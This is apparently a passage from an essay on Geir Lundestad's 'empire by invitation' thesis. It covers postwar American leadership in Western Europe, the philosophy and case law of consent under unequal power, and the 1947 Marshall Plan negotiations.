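# Empire by Invitation: European Consent to American Leadership after 1945, and What Consent to a Dominant AI Would Require

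## The United States and Western Europe after 1945

Between 1945 and 1951 the United States became the leading power in Western Europe. It paid for much of the region's recovery, signed its first peacetime military alliance outside the Western Hemisphere, and supplied the general who commanded the alliance's forces. Most of the countries kept their own parliaments, courts and armies throughout, and several of their governments had pressed Washington to do more, and sooner. Historians have never fully agreed on what to call this arrangement. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad proposed a name in *Empire by Invitation?* (1986), and it stuck, probably because people do not normally ask to join an empire. If the Western Europeans did ask, their case is a good test of whether a very strong party and some much weaker ones can reach an arrangement that deserves to be called consensual.

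### An unequal start

American industry came out of the war undamaged and much larger than before. Lundestad put American output in 1945 at about half of the world's total. Estimates that adjust for price differences between countries are lower, at somewhat more than a quarter by 1950, but by either measure no other economy came close. The United States was also the only country with atomic weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

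Even Britain, the strongest state in Western Europe, had sold much of its foreign investment to pay for the war. Its exports in 1944 were less than a third of their pre-war volume. The government expected the country to spend about £750 million more abroad in 1946 than it earned there. The food and machinery Britain needed came largely from North America, so the main shortage was of dollars. France, Italy and the Netherlands had been battlegrounds and were worse off. Four foreign armies occupied Germany. The Soviet Union had the largest army on the continent, but it had lost some 27 million people and much of the industry in its western regions.

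None of this obliged the Americans to stay. John Lewis Gaddis, in *Two Cold War Empires*, points out that they had been in a similar position in 1918. American troops had helped to decide a European war, Europe's recovery depended on American money, and crowds greeted President Woodrow Wilson rapturously. The Senate then rejected membership in the League of Nations, and during the 1920s American help for Europe came only through private initiatives that the government quietly coordinated. Gaddis attributes the different outcome after 1945 to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which persuaded most Americans that staying out of foreign conflicts could leave them open to attack. Military planners in Washington wanted overseas bases and a large peacetime force even before they had identified the next enemy.

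The number of American soldiers in Europe fell from about three million when Germany surrendered in May 1945 to fewer than 400,000 a year later.

### From Lend-Lease to a NATO command

In August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender, President Harry Truman stopped Lend-Lease, the wartime programme that had supplied the Allies without requiring cash payment. British negotiators went to Washington for help and secured a loan of $3.75 billion in December. In February 1947 Britain told the United States that it could no longer afford to support the governments of Greece and Turkey. In March Truman asked Congress for $400 million to replace British aid. In the same speech he promised American support to free peoples under threat, a commitment that became known as the Truman Doctrine.

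On 5 June 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall offered American help with a recovery programme if the Europeans drew one up together. Sixteen governments met in Paris that summer to draft the programme. The Soviet delegation had already walked out of the preliminary talks, and Moscow then made the Czechoslovak government withdraw its acceptance. Congress passed the European Recovery Program, usually called the Marshall Plan, in April 1948. It ran until 1952 and provided roughly $13 billion.

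Military cooperation developed in parallel. Communists took power in Prague in February 1948. In March Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, a defence pact, partly to draw in the United States. In June Stalin closed the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which American and British aircraft then supplied for almost a year. On 4 April 1949 twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty, whose Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

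The North Atlantic Treaty at first had very few troops behind its promise of mutual defense. The allies began to build a joint force after June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South and governments on both sides of the Atlantic began to fear a similar invasion in divided Germany. In December 1950 the allies appointed the American general Dwight Eisenhower supreme commander of this force. His headquarters in Paris began work in April 1951, and four more American divisions crossed to Europe that year.

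### Lundestad's two claims

Lundestad's article covers the years 1945 to 1952 and makes two arguments, which are easy to run together.

Lundestad's first argument was that American expansion in the early postwar years was more striking than Soviet expansion. American influence reached most corners of the world, while the Soviet Union had little influence beyond its own border areas, vast as those were. He looked briefly at Asia and Africa and gave most of his attention to the change in Western Europe. The argument was provocative in 1986, especially from a historian in a NATO country, because the familiar account was that the Soviet Union expanded and the United States reacted. He is plainly right about geographical reach, but Moscow had deeper control, since it was choosing governments in Warsaw and Bucharest and Washington could not do that in Paris or The Hague.

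The second claim is that if the United States did acquire something like an empire in Western Europe, the Europeans had to a large extent invited it in. Their governments asked for economic help, then for a military guarantee, and then for troops. There is no comparable record of governments in Eastern Europe freely inviting Soviet power.

Lundestad set limits on this second claim that later users of the slogan have often dropped. The United States had its own strategic and economic motives, and the Europeans did not force it to act against its will. "To a large extent" also allows for cases where Washington pushed, threatened or worked covertly. Lundestad therefore claimed only that American interests and European requests coincided, and that an account of the causes is wrong if it omits the requests.

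Gaddis's comparison with the 1920s supports that caution. Europe was also exhausted and receptive in 1919, but this was not enough to produce an American empire, because the Americans did not want one. The comparison also somewhat weakens the opposite view that American economic strength was bound to spill over into Europe eventually, since the United States already had that strength in 1919 and it did not spill over then.

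### Where this stood among historians

Lundestad was writing near the end of a long and bitter argument over who started the Cold War. *Towards a Critical Historiography of Orthodox-Revisionist Debates* (Gwinn, 2009) gives the usual outline. Traditionalist (or orthodox) historians, dominant from the 1940s to the early 1960s, blamed Soviet expansion, which they attributed to the goal of exporting revolution. In their account, the United States was largely passive and turned to containing the Soviet Union in 1947 because nothing else had worked.

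From the mid-1960s, revisionists reversed this account. They explained American expansion mainly by economic and strategic interests, and Soviet conduct by fear for security. Their emphases differed. William Appleman Williams wrote about an "open door" empire built on access to markets, Gar Alperovitz about the use of the atomic bomb as a diplomatic lever, and Gabriel Kolko about the needs of American capitalism. The timing partly reflected fading memories of Stalin. *Origins of the Cold War*, an essay from that decade, suggested that readers with no vivid memory of him might picture the Russia of the 1940s as the milder and seedier country they knew from the 1960s. The Vietnam War also strengthened revisionism. Gwinn notes that the quarrel grew so heated because it concerned America's moral standing as well as the facts of 1947.

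Post-revisionists, of whom Gaddis is the best known, tried from the mid-1970s to move away from blame and stressed geography, the balance of power, and what each side feared. According to Passport (2023), a periodical for historians of American foreign relations, Gaddis granted in 1983 that there was merit in studying the United States as an empire but rejected the anti-capitalist explanation that had come with the idea. His later account also describes an American empire, but one with little imperial design behind it. Washington, in his view, had enough trouble running occupied Germany and Japan and did not want to administer more. He quotes the State Department official John Hickerson, who said in 1948 that the aim was a European organisation "strong enough to say 'no'" to both the Soviet Union and the United States. Gaddis argues that Stalin's treatment of his own half of Europe pushed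 Western Europeans towards the American alternative.

Lundestad fits best among the post-revisionists, though he borrows from both older camps. He agrees with the revisionists that American expansion was enormous and that historians should say so, and with the traditionalists that Western Europe mostly welcomed it. All three schools had tended to neglect the Europeans, treating them as living with decisions made in Washington and Moscow. In his account, British, French and Norwegian ministers pursue their own aims and sometimes get the Americans to act sooner or differently than they might have otherwise. According to Gwinn, the division into three schools had broken down by the late 1980s, and historians of the Cold War went on to work from the archives of many countries.

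### Empire, hegemony, leadership

For most of the Cold War, only hostile critics spoke of an American empire. According to openDemocracy, some writers later adopted the term as a neutral description, and others used it with warm approval. The term became less informative as its use widened. In *Is America an Empire?*, Groh and Lockhart (2015) complain that historians now stretch "the imperial" to cover everything from missionary work to drone strikes, and they ask for firmer boundaries.

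In *Is the U.S. an Empire?*, written on the eve of the Iraq war, Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, draws a clear distinction between empire and hegemony. He defines empire as one political unit holding final authority over the vital political decisions of another. This need not involve governors or garrisons, and most empires have ruled indirectly. A hegemon is first among equals. It manages the system, and the other states can reach no final decision without it, but it cannot simply impose a result. Hegemony in this sense is leadership by a state so much stronger than the others that it largely sets the rules, while they remain formally independent. Plain leadership requires less. A state leads when others adopt its proposals because the proposals suit them, so they may follow it on trade but not on China.

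Western Europe around 1950 falls mostly under the second heading. Groh and Lockhart cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that the centre of an empire exercises military and fiscal control over its periphery and extracts compliance, tribute and military collaboration. The United States got military collaboration from Western Europe, but tribute is harder to find, since money was flowing from the United States to Europe. Dobson and Marsh observe that after 1950 Washington could not topple inconvenient leaders in Western Europe, build client states there, or use economic aid to decide outcomes. The big exception is western Germany, where the United States, Britain and France held final authority as occupiers and kept some reserved powers until 1955. By Schroeder's test that was imperial rule, whatever its purposes, and the Germans had not invited it.

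A state can also relate differently to different countries. Groh and Lockhart count American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s as imperial behaviour, though the United States was a hegemon elsewhere. The European record alone therefore does not prove what American power was like in general.

Some historians would drop the word "empire" for the post-war period. A. G. Hopkins, who wrote a global history of the American empire, calls it a misnomer after 1945 because the conditions that had sustained territorial empires no longer applied. He prefers to call the United States an aspiring hegemon. *Compulsory Empire* (2024), a review article on his book and two others, responds that empires have always been patchworks. It cites the island territories that Washington kept and some 800 overseas bases, and, citing Lundestad, it includes the "invited" empire among the forms that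 a strict territorial definition misses.

The sharpest exchange came after Lundestad returned to the subject in a 2012 book, *The Rise and Decline of the American "Empire"*. Three political scientists reviewed it in Wohlforth, Layne and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 5* (2014), published by the history network H-Diplo. The book defined empire loosely, as a hierarchy in which one power is clearly much stronger than any other and has considerable influence over the rest. James Lebovic remarked that "hegemon" is the polite word for the same idea and that "empire" suggests exploitation. He thought Lundestad knew this and had chosen the word carefully.

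Robert Lieber rejected the term "empire", writing that a sphere of influence is not an empire and that influence is not control. He compared two cases. When Hungary's leaders tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, Soviet tanks fought their way through Budapest, and the prime minister, Imre Nagy, was later put to death. When Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command a decade later, France faced criticism and recrimination. For Lieber, using one word for both relationships obscures the most important fact about them. He also cited Lundestad's own observation that America's influence over its allies often fell short of its strength, and argued that "empire" therefore seems a strange name for the result.

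In his reply, Lundestad repeated a contrast he had been drawing since the 1980s, that Soviet rule was largely imposed, British rule had lasted because few opposed it, and American "rule" (his quotation marks) "was frequently invited". He compared them to argue that American influence lasted longer, spread wider and in many places went deeper than Soviet or British influence. He misremembered Lieber's example, Hungary, as Czechoslovakia in 1968. The error matters slightly because the Hungarians had announced that they were leaving the Warsaw Pact, while the Czechoslovak leaders had promised to stay.

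Lundestad and Lieber largely agree on the facts. Both think that Moscow coerced its allies and that Washington, on the whole, did not. Lieber has the better argument about the word "empire", since a definition that requires only unequal strength and considerable influence would cover nearly every large country with small neighbours. Lundestad's evidence concerns how the Americans came in, whereas Lieber's example of Budapest and Paris shows what happened to allies who changed their minds. The word "invitation" leaves that second matter open, because a government can sincerely invite a foreign power in without knowing whether it will leave when asked.

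## What makes consent count

Consent is an agreement that changes what one party may rightfully do to another. Taking a neighbour's bicycle is stealing unless the neighbour has agreed to lend it. Similarly, an invitation can make foreign troops guests rather than occupiers, but only if the agreement behind it is sound.

Most of what philosophers and judges have required for a weak party's consent to a much stronger one comes down to five conditions. Someone entitled to speak for the weaker party must agree, and that person must have adequate information. The weaker party must have a reasonable alternative, meaning one it could take without unbearable loss. The party that benefits must not have obtained the agreement by a threat, and the weaker party must be able to withdraw later. Each condition causes problems if applied strictly. Before considering these conditions, one has to establish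 whether anyone agreed at all.

### Agreeing, staying and benefiting

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. Since few people have ever sworn to obey one, he distinguished express consent from tacit consent, which people give by their conduct. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways tacitly agrees to obey its laws while doing so. That obligation ends when the person gives up the land and leaves. Express consent makes someone a full member of the society, and Locke thought it permanent unless the government collapsed or formally released the person.

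Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that staying in a country shows agreement only if people believe they have a choice. Most believe they owe allegiance by birth, and many, like a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages, could not leave anyway. Hume compared this labourer to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who stays because he would drown if he left. It would be absurd to infer that he accepts the captain's authority. Hume considered consent the best foundation a government could have, but he thought it very rare, because almost every government he knew of had begun in conquest or usurpation. The truest tacit consent he could find was that of a foreigner who knows a country's ruler and laws before settling there.

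A government that signs a treaty after reading it is much like Hume's foreigner, who knows a country's laws before he settles there. Occupied western Germany in 1945 was closer to Hume's sleeping passenger, who was carried aboard a ship without being asked and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons later defended a narrow version of tacit consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He argued that silence can be consent, as when a chairman announces a meeting, asks for objections and hears none. But the people in the room must know that their silence will count as consent, they must have time and an easy way to object, and objecting must not ruin them. Living in a country meets almost none of these requirements.

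Receiving benefits does not amount to consent either. People can enjoy clean streets or military protection without intending to agree to anything, and often they could not avoid the benefit if they tried. Even those who seek it out may owe only gratitude or a fair share of the cost, and neither is a promise to obey. On this view, a Dutch family that ate bread made from American wheat in 1948 had not consented to American leadership. A government that had asked for the wheat had agreed to the conditions attached to it, but not to whatever else Washington might want.

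Hanna Pitkin drew a more radical conclusion from Locke's difficulties in two articles in 1965 and 1966. Her complaint, as summarised in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022), is that Locke makes individual consent essential and then finds it in everyone who lives in the territory, so people who have consented and people who have not end up under the same rule. Pitkin thought the real question was what kind of government they lived under. On her view, which philosophers call hypothetical consent, people ought to obey a government that deserves their consent, whether or not they have given it, and they may have a duty to resist one that does not.

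Courts sometimes reason in much the same way. Lennox-King's *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* (2007) describes a French steamer that got into trouble off the Bristol Channel. Its captain hired two tugs and refused a third, but one of the hired tugs would not do the job without the third, which joined in anyway. In 1902 the court rewarded all three because a prudent captain would have accepted the help, though it took his refusal into account and kept the sum moderate. The award may well have been fair, but it would be misleading to say that the captain had consented to help he refused. Pitkin's test has the same weakness when applied between states, since a powerful country could pass it by governing its neighbours well against their will. Hypothetical consent is a way of judging how good an arrangement is, but it cannot show that anyone invited it.

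### The five conditions and their difficulties

A country cannot agree to anything in person, so its consent must come from someone entitled to speak for it. Otherwise a faction could give away what belongs to everyone. Locke's solution was to let the majority decide for everyone who has joined the community. A society that required unanimity would break up almost at once, he argued, because illness and business alone would keep many people from the assembly.

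Hume doubted that majorities had decided much. When Parliament changed the royal succession after the Revolution of 1688, he wrote, a majority of seven hundred men settled the matter for nearly ten million people. Most of the ten million were probably content, but nobody gave them the choice. He was harsher about foreign rulers, arguing that even when a nation acquires one peacefully, through a royal marriage or a will, its own rulers are disposing of it like a dowry or a legacy. By Hume's standard hardly any state has consented to anything, which seems too strict to be useful. It makes more sense to treat the entitlement to speak for a country as a matter of degree. An elected parliament that debates a treaty in public, and whose members can lose their seats over it, has more of it than a cabinet that signs in secret.

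Adequate information matters because people agree to an arrangement as they understand it. The English Court of Appeal case *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974) concerned Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer whose son's company owed the bank money. When the bank first asked for a large guarantee, its assistant manager left the papers with Bundy overnight, and his solicitor told him that £5,000 was the most he could afford. A new assistant manager later arrived with the forms already filled in. Bundy signed on the spot, for a total of £11,000 secured on a house worth about £10,000. "I simply sat back and did what they said," he told the trial judge. The judges on appeal released him from the agreement, although they accepted that the manager had acted in good faith. It had not occurred to the manager that the bank's interests and Bundy's might conflict.

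If consent required full information, no lasting agreement would count, because nobody can fully foresee how a long arrangement will turn out. In 1949 no minister could know what an Atlantic alliance would look like twenty years later. A more workable rule is that the stronger party should not withhold important facts and the weaker party should have time to get independent advice. This rule does not protect people in extreme need, who may knowingly agree to a terrible bargain, as Lord Denning remarked in Lloyds Bank v Bundy.

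Hume's sleeping passenger is the classic argument that consent requires a reasonable alternative. If someone could not have refused, we learn little from their agreement about what they think of the arrangement. But a patient's consent to emergency surgery matters even when the only alternative is death, because a surgeon who operated over the patient's protests would wrong them. A lack of alternatives therefore does not cancel consent altogether, but it does make consent poor evidence that the terms were acceptable, which matters in cases of rescue.

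The fourth condition rules out threats by the party that benefits. If threats could produce valid consent, the strong could give themselves permission to do anything. English courts also look at how the weaker party got into difficulty. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), Lord Hodge discussed an earlier dispute in which shipowners promised a vessel to one customer and then hired it out to another. They assured the first customer that they would find a substitute and pay for any losses, so it did not look elsewhere. When time had run out, they offered the substitute only if the customer gave up its claims for compensation. The customer agreed under protest, and the arbitrators decided that it could cancel the agreement because the owners had manoeuvred it into a position where it could not refuse.

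It matters who caused the danger, even though the weaker party has the same bad options either way. Consent affects what the other party may rightfully do, so that party's conduct is relevant. Someone who caused the danger already owes help and has no right to sell it. It is harder to say when hard bargaining becomes a threat. A bank that refuses to lend is usually only declining to give what it does not owe, however much the borrower needs the money.

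Locke would have rejected the last condition, withdrawal, for express consent, which he considered permanent. But another of his arguments supports it. He held that a father cannot bind his son by any agreement, because the grown son is as free as the father was. States outlive the citizens on whose behalf they sign treaties, so an alliance that no member could ever leave would bind people who had no say in it. It would also make their loyalty hard to interpret. Hume mentions a Roman knight whom the emperor Tiberius treated as a criminal for trying to flee to the Parthians. After that, other Romans' staying was hardly a sign that they approved of him.

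However, a promise that either side can drop at any moment is worth very little. An ally who might leave in the middle of a crisis offers poor protection, and the stronger state may not send troops or money on those terms. Notice periods and the settlement of debts solve most of this problem. The weaker party must also expect to lose the arrangement's benefits when it leaves. That loss can be heavy, but it is different from the stronger party invading or organising a coup to keep the weaker one in.

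### Rescue at an extortionate price

In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna*, an English case heard in 1903, the master of a tug demanded at least £1,000 before he would pass a rope to a ship in danger. Cooper (1996), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, cites this as a clearly extortionate demand. The case is difficult because the ship's side wanted the rope and agreed to the price, and the tug had done nothing to cause the danger.

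Suppose the tug's master had rammed the ship himself and then asked for money to keep it off the rocks. This would be a threat, and the captain's agreement would be worthless even at a price of £10, because the master had no right to put the ship in danger or to leave it there. Suppose instead that a storm or a hostile warship had endangered the ship, and the tug offered to help for a normal fee. The captain would have no real alternative, but the tug would have improved his position, and he would owe the money. In the actual case, the tug also offered help against a danger it had not created, but its master exploited the captain's desperation to charge far more than the work was worth.

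Western European governments that feared the Soviet Union were like a ship threatened by a third party. Their fear made an American offer of protection hard to refuse, but that alone did not make the offer a threat.

The complaint against the tug is probably best understood as being about how the two sides divided the gain from the rescue. The captain had good reason to pay a generous fee, but the tug could claim the rest of the £1,000 only because he had nowhere else to go. This would explain how the tug can be at fault even though the ship was better off paying £1,000 than it would have been if the tug had steamed past and let it sink.

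Admiralty courts, which deal with maritime disputes, had reached a similar view by the late nineteenth century. Sir Robert Phillimore observed in 1876 that captains in a sense accept all salvage under compulsion, since they give up part of their property to avoid losing the whole. If that alone made agreements invalid, no rescuer could rely on one. In an 1891 case, the judge required both unequal positions and an exorbitant sum before he would refuse to enforce an agreement. As Lennox-King explains, courts applying ordinary contract law mostly examine the quality of the consent, while those applying salvage law also examine the fairness of the terms. Under the Salvage Convention of 1989, a court can change or annul an agreement if danger influenced it and its terms are inequitable, even if the rescuer did not know about the danger.

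Judges have been more reluctant to intervene on land. In Bundy's case Lord Denning tried to bring salvage and several other kinds of case under one principle, which he called "inequality of bargaining power". In 2021 the UK Supreme Court said that English law has no such doctrine. Judges have good reason to be cautious, because hardly any two parties are equal and a court cannot reopen every bargain. Denning himself accepted that the common law would not help a homeless man who agreed to a high rent to get a roof over his head.

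Cooper describes an earlier rescue in more detail. In September 1875 the steamship *Medina*, carrying 550 pilgrims from Sumatra to Jeddah, struck a rock in the Red Sea. The passengers and crew crowded onto the rock, which stood only six feet above the water. The crew of the *Timor* saw their distress signals and came over. The *Medina*'s captain offered the *Timor*'s master £1,500, then £2,000, to take everyone to Jeddah. The master wanted £4,000 and refused to let an arbitrator set the figure. The weather was fine, but a change could have drowned everyone on the rock, so the captain agreed to pay £4,000. The judges later set the agreement aside and awarded the *Timor*'s owners £1,800.

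The captain had asked for help and made the first offer, but he had still been willing to pay more than the judges thought fair. A request for rescue shows only that the person prefers rescue to disaster, not what that person would have paid if a second ship had also offered help. In the American case *Spreckels v. The Jessomene* (1891), a ship's danger made help valuable but also made her master's agreement a poor guide to its price. A tug captain had threatened to leave the ship to her fate unless the master agreed to pay $12,000. The tug's side argued that the ship had been in great danger, presumably to justify the price. The court answered that if this was true, the master had agreed under compulsion and the agreement did not bind the ship.

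The shipping industry's remedy is Lloyd's Open Form, the standard salvage contract. The captain and the salvor agree to the rescue at once without setting a price, and an arbitrator decides the payment afterwards, when nobody is in danger.

European governments that asked for American help after 1945 had no such arbitrator. Lundestad's evidence of these requests is good reason to think they wanted the Americans to come, but it doesn't show whether the terms were fair. To judge that, we need to know what the Americans asked for in return, whether the Europeans could bargain over it, and whether they could reopen the arrangement once they were stronger.

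### Lake's exchange of order for compliance

David Lake, an American political scientist, uses a less demanding idea of agreement. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he argues that one state can have authority over another without conquering it. The dominant state provides order, mainly protection against attack and stable rules for trade. In return, the subordinate states comply with many of its wishes, which they regard as legitimate. The arrangement lasts as long as both sides do better with it than without it. This gives the dominant state a reason to restrain itself, because if it abuses its position, the others will stop regarding its demands as legitimate and it will have to rely more on force.

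Lake tries to measure this authority. For security, he uses the number of American troops in a country relative to its population, and the extent to which the country has allies that are not also American allies. He finds that countries under more American authority tend to spend a smaller share of their income on defence and are more likely to join American-led wars. Both findings fit a bargain in which the United States supplies protection and the other country follows its lead.

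An exchange of this kind can exist without moral consent. Lake wants to explain why states comply, while moral consent concerns whether anyone has a right to their compliance. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection also gets some order in return. Charles Tilly compared the making of European states to organised crime because rulers often charged their subjects for protection against dangers they had helped create. Lake could answer that subordinate states accept the leader's authority, whereas the shopkeeper does not think the gang has any right to the money.

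That difference is real, but accepting a power as rightful is not the same as having chosen it. Hume described how people first obey a usurper out of fear and necessity, and over time come to regard his family as their lawful princes. By then their belief is sincere, but it formed under a power they were never free to refuse. Lake's exchange is also between states, so a government can gain from it while much of its population loses. His security measures count troops and alliances, which a dictator can agree to as easily as a parliament can.

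## How European governments sought economic aid

European governments were asking Washington for money almost two years before George Marshall offered them a recovery programme. The requests of 1945 and 1946 are the clearest evidence for Lundestad's second claim, because there was no American programme to apply to yet. The requests of 1947 are much better documented but harder to interpret, because American officials encouraged the Europeans to apply, told them what the application should contain, and sent the first version back.

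### Loans before the Marshall Plan

The British were the first to seek aid. After Truman stopped Lend-Lease, the economist John Maynard Keynes led a delegation to Washington, hoping for about $5 billion, preferably as a gift, otherwise as an interest-free loan. American officials argued over whether to offer $3.5 billion or $4 billion. Truman split the difference, and Britain borrowed $3.75 billion at 2 per cent. Several ministers disliked the terms, but they could see no other way to pay for imports on that scale.

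The French sent Léon Blum, a former prime minister, to Washington in the spring of 1946, and he came home with much less than his government had wanted. In *Debt Diplomacy and Trust*, Rosier (2021) calls the American approach to these loans, and to aid for Greece, transactional. Officials dealt with one country at a time and looked for commercial and political concessions in return. Rosier thinks the concessions served only American interests. The borrowers were still willing, since they had gone to get dollars and got some, but the Americans were not simply responding to appeals.

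Lundestad found that between July 1945 and June 1947 Western Europe received more American aid per year than it later did under the Marshall Plan. Most of those two years came before the Truman Doctrine, so Europe's requests and America's aid did not depend on a declared Cold War. The comparison makes the early aid look somewhat more generous than it was, because much of it was lent, whereas most Marshall aid, as Ritschl notes in *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, came as grants.

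By the spring of 1947, European governments were running out of dollars. William Clayton, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was in Geneva for trade talks and met treasury officials from several European countries. Jean Monnet, who ran France's reconstruction plan, visited him repeatedly. Clayton (1962), in *The Reminiscences of William Lockart Clayton*, recalled that France and Italy had to import large amounts of wheat and had almost nothing left to pay for it. Farmers were keeping their produce because paper money bought nothing they needed. Clayton described all this in a memorandum on the flight home, and he believed that Marshall's speech drew on it. European officials had therefore made their case informally, before any offer existed, to an American official who helped shape it.

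### An opening written in Washington

Cairncross notes in *Marshall Plan* that articles and State Department memoranda were already discussing a recovery plan for the whole continent that spring. In May George Kennan, who had just taken charge of the department's new Policy Planning Staff, listed some principles for the plan in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Kennan)*. He wanted a European country to start the programme if possible, the British to agree to the American part in advance, and Washington to be able to cut off the aid at once if Communists sabotaged or misused it.

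Kennan explained the first of these at a meeting of senior officials on 28 May. According to the State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe*, he thought the Europeans had to acknowledge the plan as theirs, or powerful groups would leave the whole burden to the United States and blame it for every failure. Two colleagues, Benjamin Cohen and Willard Thorp, doubted that the Europeans could agree on anything sound and wanted Washington to take more of the initiative. Charles Bohlen, a specialist on Russia, suggested a compromise: the Americans should press the Europeans hard to do the planning themselves, by stressing how bad their situation was and making clear that aid was politically possible only if they cooperated.

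Clayton had been blunter in his memorandum, writing that the United States "must run this show". He later explained that he was thinking of the United Nations relief agency, UNRRA, where countries receiving aid had voted on how to spend largely American money.

Bohlen then drafted the speech, using Kennan's and Clayton's memoranda. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Speech* adds that nobody discussed it with other governments beforehand. At Harvard on 5 June, Marshall said it would be neither fitting nor effective for the United States to draw up a recovery programme on its own. "The initiative, I think, must come from Europe," he said, offering "friendly aid" in drafting the programme. Bohlen had recommended strong pressure a week earlier. That was compatible with leaving the initiative to Europe, but the speech did not mention it.

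### Bevin, Bidault and Molotov

Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, learned of Marshall's speech from the BBC. His embassy in Washington had sent its summary by surface mail, according to Bethell's *The Marshall Plan's sleeper start*. This is weak evidence against the idea that the two governments had planned the exchange together, since a minister who was expecting the speech would have arranged to get the summary sooner. But the BBC's correspondent was working from an advance text obtained from the State Department.

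Bevin reacted quickly, and the UK Government's *What's the context?* (2017) gives him much of the credit for organising a European response. Other governments were interested too. The file list in the State Department's *The genesis of a European Recovery Program (June–September)* includes letters to Marshall from the British, Italian and Dutch ambassadors, all within two weeks of his speech. Bevin told the House of Commons that he had gone to Paris to see the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, and that they had invited their Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to join them (Hansard, 1947).

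The British and French were not counting on the Soviets to say yes. Caffery (1947), in *The Ambassador in France (Caffery) to the Secretary of State*, reported on 19 June that the British claimed to have "a firm verbal commitment" from the French to carry on if the Soviets refused. A week later in London, Bevin asked Clayton whether the United States would support the British if they went ahead without the Soviet Union, and Clayton said it would. The American minutes of that conversation, George Washington University's *Summary of Third Meeting of Under Secretary Clayton and Ambassador* (1947), also record Clayton saying that Soviet policy on European recovery would have to change radically before Americans would approve money for Moscow.

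The minutes are also the best record of how Bevin prepared his request, which he checked with the Americans before submitting it. He had a written summary of the previous days' talks and wanted to be sure that it reflected the American administration's approach. Clayton thought it did, but he could only predict what the administration would recommend to Congress. The administration had not yet decided what it wanted to see in a request, and Clayton admitted that Washington's thinking so far had been "meager indeed" and had taken place almost entirely inside the State Department. Bevin planned for a small committee of perhaps five countries to write proposals by early August. He also advised the Americans to be careful how they talked about balanced budgets, because people in Britain had blamed the United States for their troubles during the Depression and the resentment had lasted ten years.

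Parliament heard none of this. On 1 July Phil Piratin, a Communist member, asked what message Clayton had brought, and a junior minister replied that he had brought none (Hansard, 1947). The answer was perhaps defensible, since Clayton had made no formal commitment, but it was hardly candid. Moscow was better informed, because on 28 June the London correspondent of the Soviet news agency had sent a top-secret telegram relaying an Associated Press correspondent's account of what Clayton and the ministers had arranged (TASU, 1947).

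When the three foreign ministers met in Paris, Molotov proposed that each country list its own needs and let the United States meet them. Bevin and Bidault insisted on a joint programme, which the Americans also wanted. Molotov left on 2 July, and the governments under Soviet control stayed away. Clayton, who had deliberately stayed out of Paris, said in 1962 that he had always been glad Molotov walked out.

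### Sixteen governments and one total

The sixteen-nation conference opened in Paris on 12 July. The Irish delegate, Boland (1947), wrote in *Report by Frederick H. Boland on the Committee on European Economic Co-operation* that its job was to draw up an inventory of Europe's needs and resources for the American government. The British official Oliver Franks chaired the committee that did the work. On 24 July an American diplomat gave Boland an outline of Washington's ideas, which Clayton had already explained to the British and French.

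The committee asked each government what it would need if supplies were plentiful and payment was no obstacle. Boland reported in mid-August that requests for grain alone came to more than 30 million tons for the year. The world could supply perhaps half that amount. By the end of the month, the governments had together requested about $28 billion in American aid over four years. Boland rounded this up to $30 billion, and Clayton later remembered an even higher figure.

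The Americans wanted something closer to $15 billion. They also complained that the draft report showed no firm intention to remove trade barriers or to tackle Western Europe's long-term problems together. They rejected the timber committee's entire report because it requested large quantities of wood without properly explaining what the wood was for. On 29 August Boland called their attitude extremely tough. British and Italian delegates had separately told him how much they resented the Americans' dictatorial tone. The same delegates, and the Portuguese, thought that the Americans were mainly trying to produce something Congress would pass, and that the only sensible course for the conference was to take the criticism seriously.

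Boland expected the final report to contain much that the governments would never accept "if they had a completely free choice". Two days later he gave the committee's discussion of customs unions as an example. He wrote that the sixteen countries were trying to work out how far they could go to satisfy the Americans, and that the discussion had never been about what they would do if left to themselves.

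Clayton pressed hardest for an organisation that would go on meeting after the aid had ended. Some delegates from countries that needed the money less than France and Italy said they would rather do without the money. One told him that Europeans were not used to looking over the neighbour's back fence, roughly the same objection Molotov had made. Clayton replied that perhaps the whole enterprise was a mistake and they had better forget about it. The meeting broke up on a Thursday so that three delegations could consult their governments, and all three accepted on Monday. Clayton told this story fifteen years later with evident enjoyment and may have embellished some of the dialogue, but Boland's letters from the time describe similar pressure.

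The Europeans did persuade Clayton that a customs union should wait. He had wanted them to start on one straight away, but Monnet told him that most of the countries were too weak for such an upheaval and needed to recover first.

In September the conference's executive committee brought the American embassy a report it considered ready to sign. Clayton gave them two hours of what TIME's *Unacceptable, Unconvincing* called "friendly advice", a play on Marshall's promise. Robert Lovett, the acting secretary of state, had meanwhile decided to bypass the delegates. In the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to Diplomatic Representatives* (1947), a top-secret telegram of 7 September, he told Clayton that American missions in all the capitals would be "bringing pressure directly on participating governments". He wanted a report by about 21 September that was right on the main lines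 of policy and clearly labelled as preliminary, after which the conference would continue and supply better figures. He added that Washington would have to revise the programme anyway, because American supplies, especially of food, would fall far short of the lowest requirements that European governments could defend at home.

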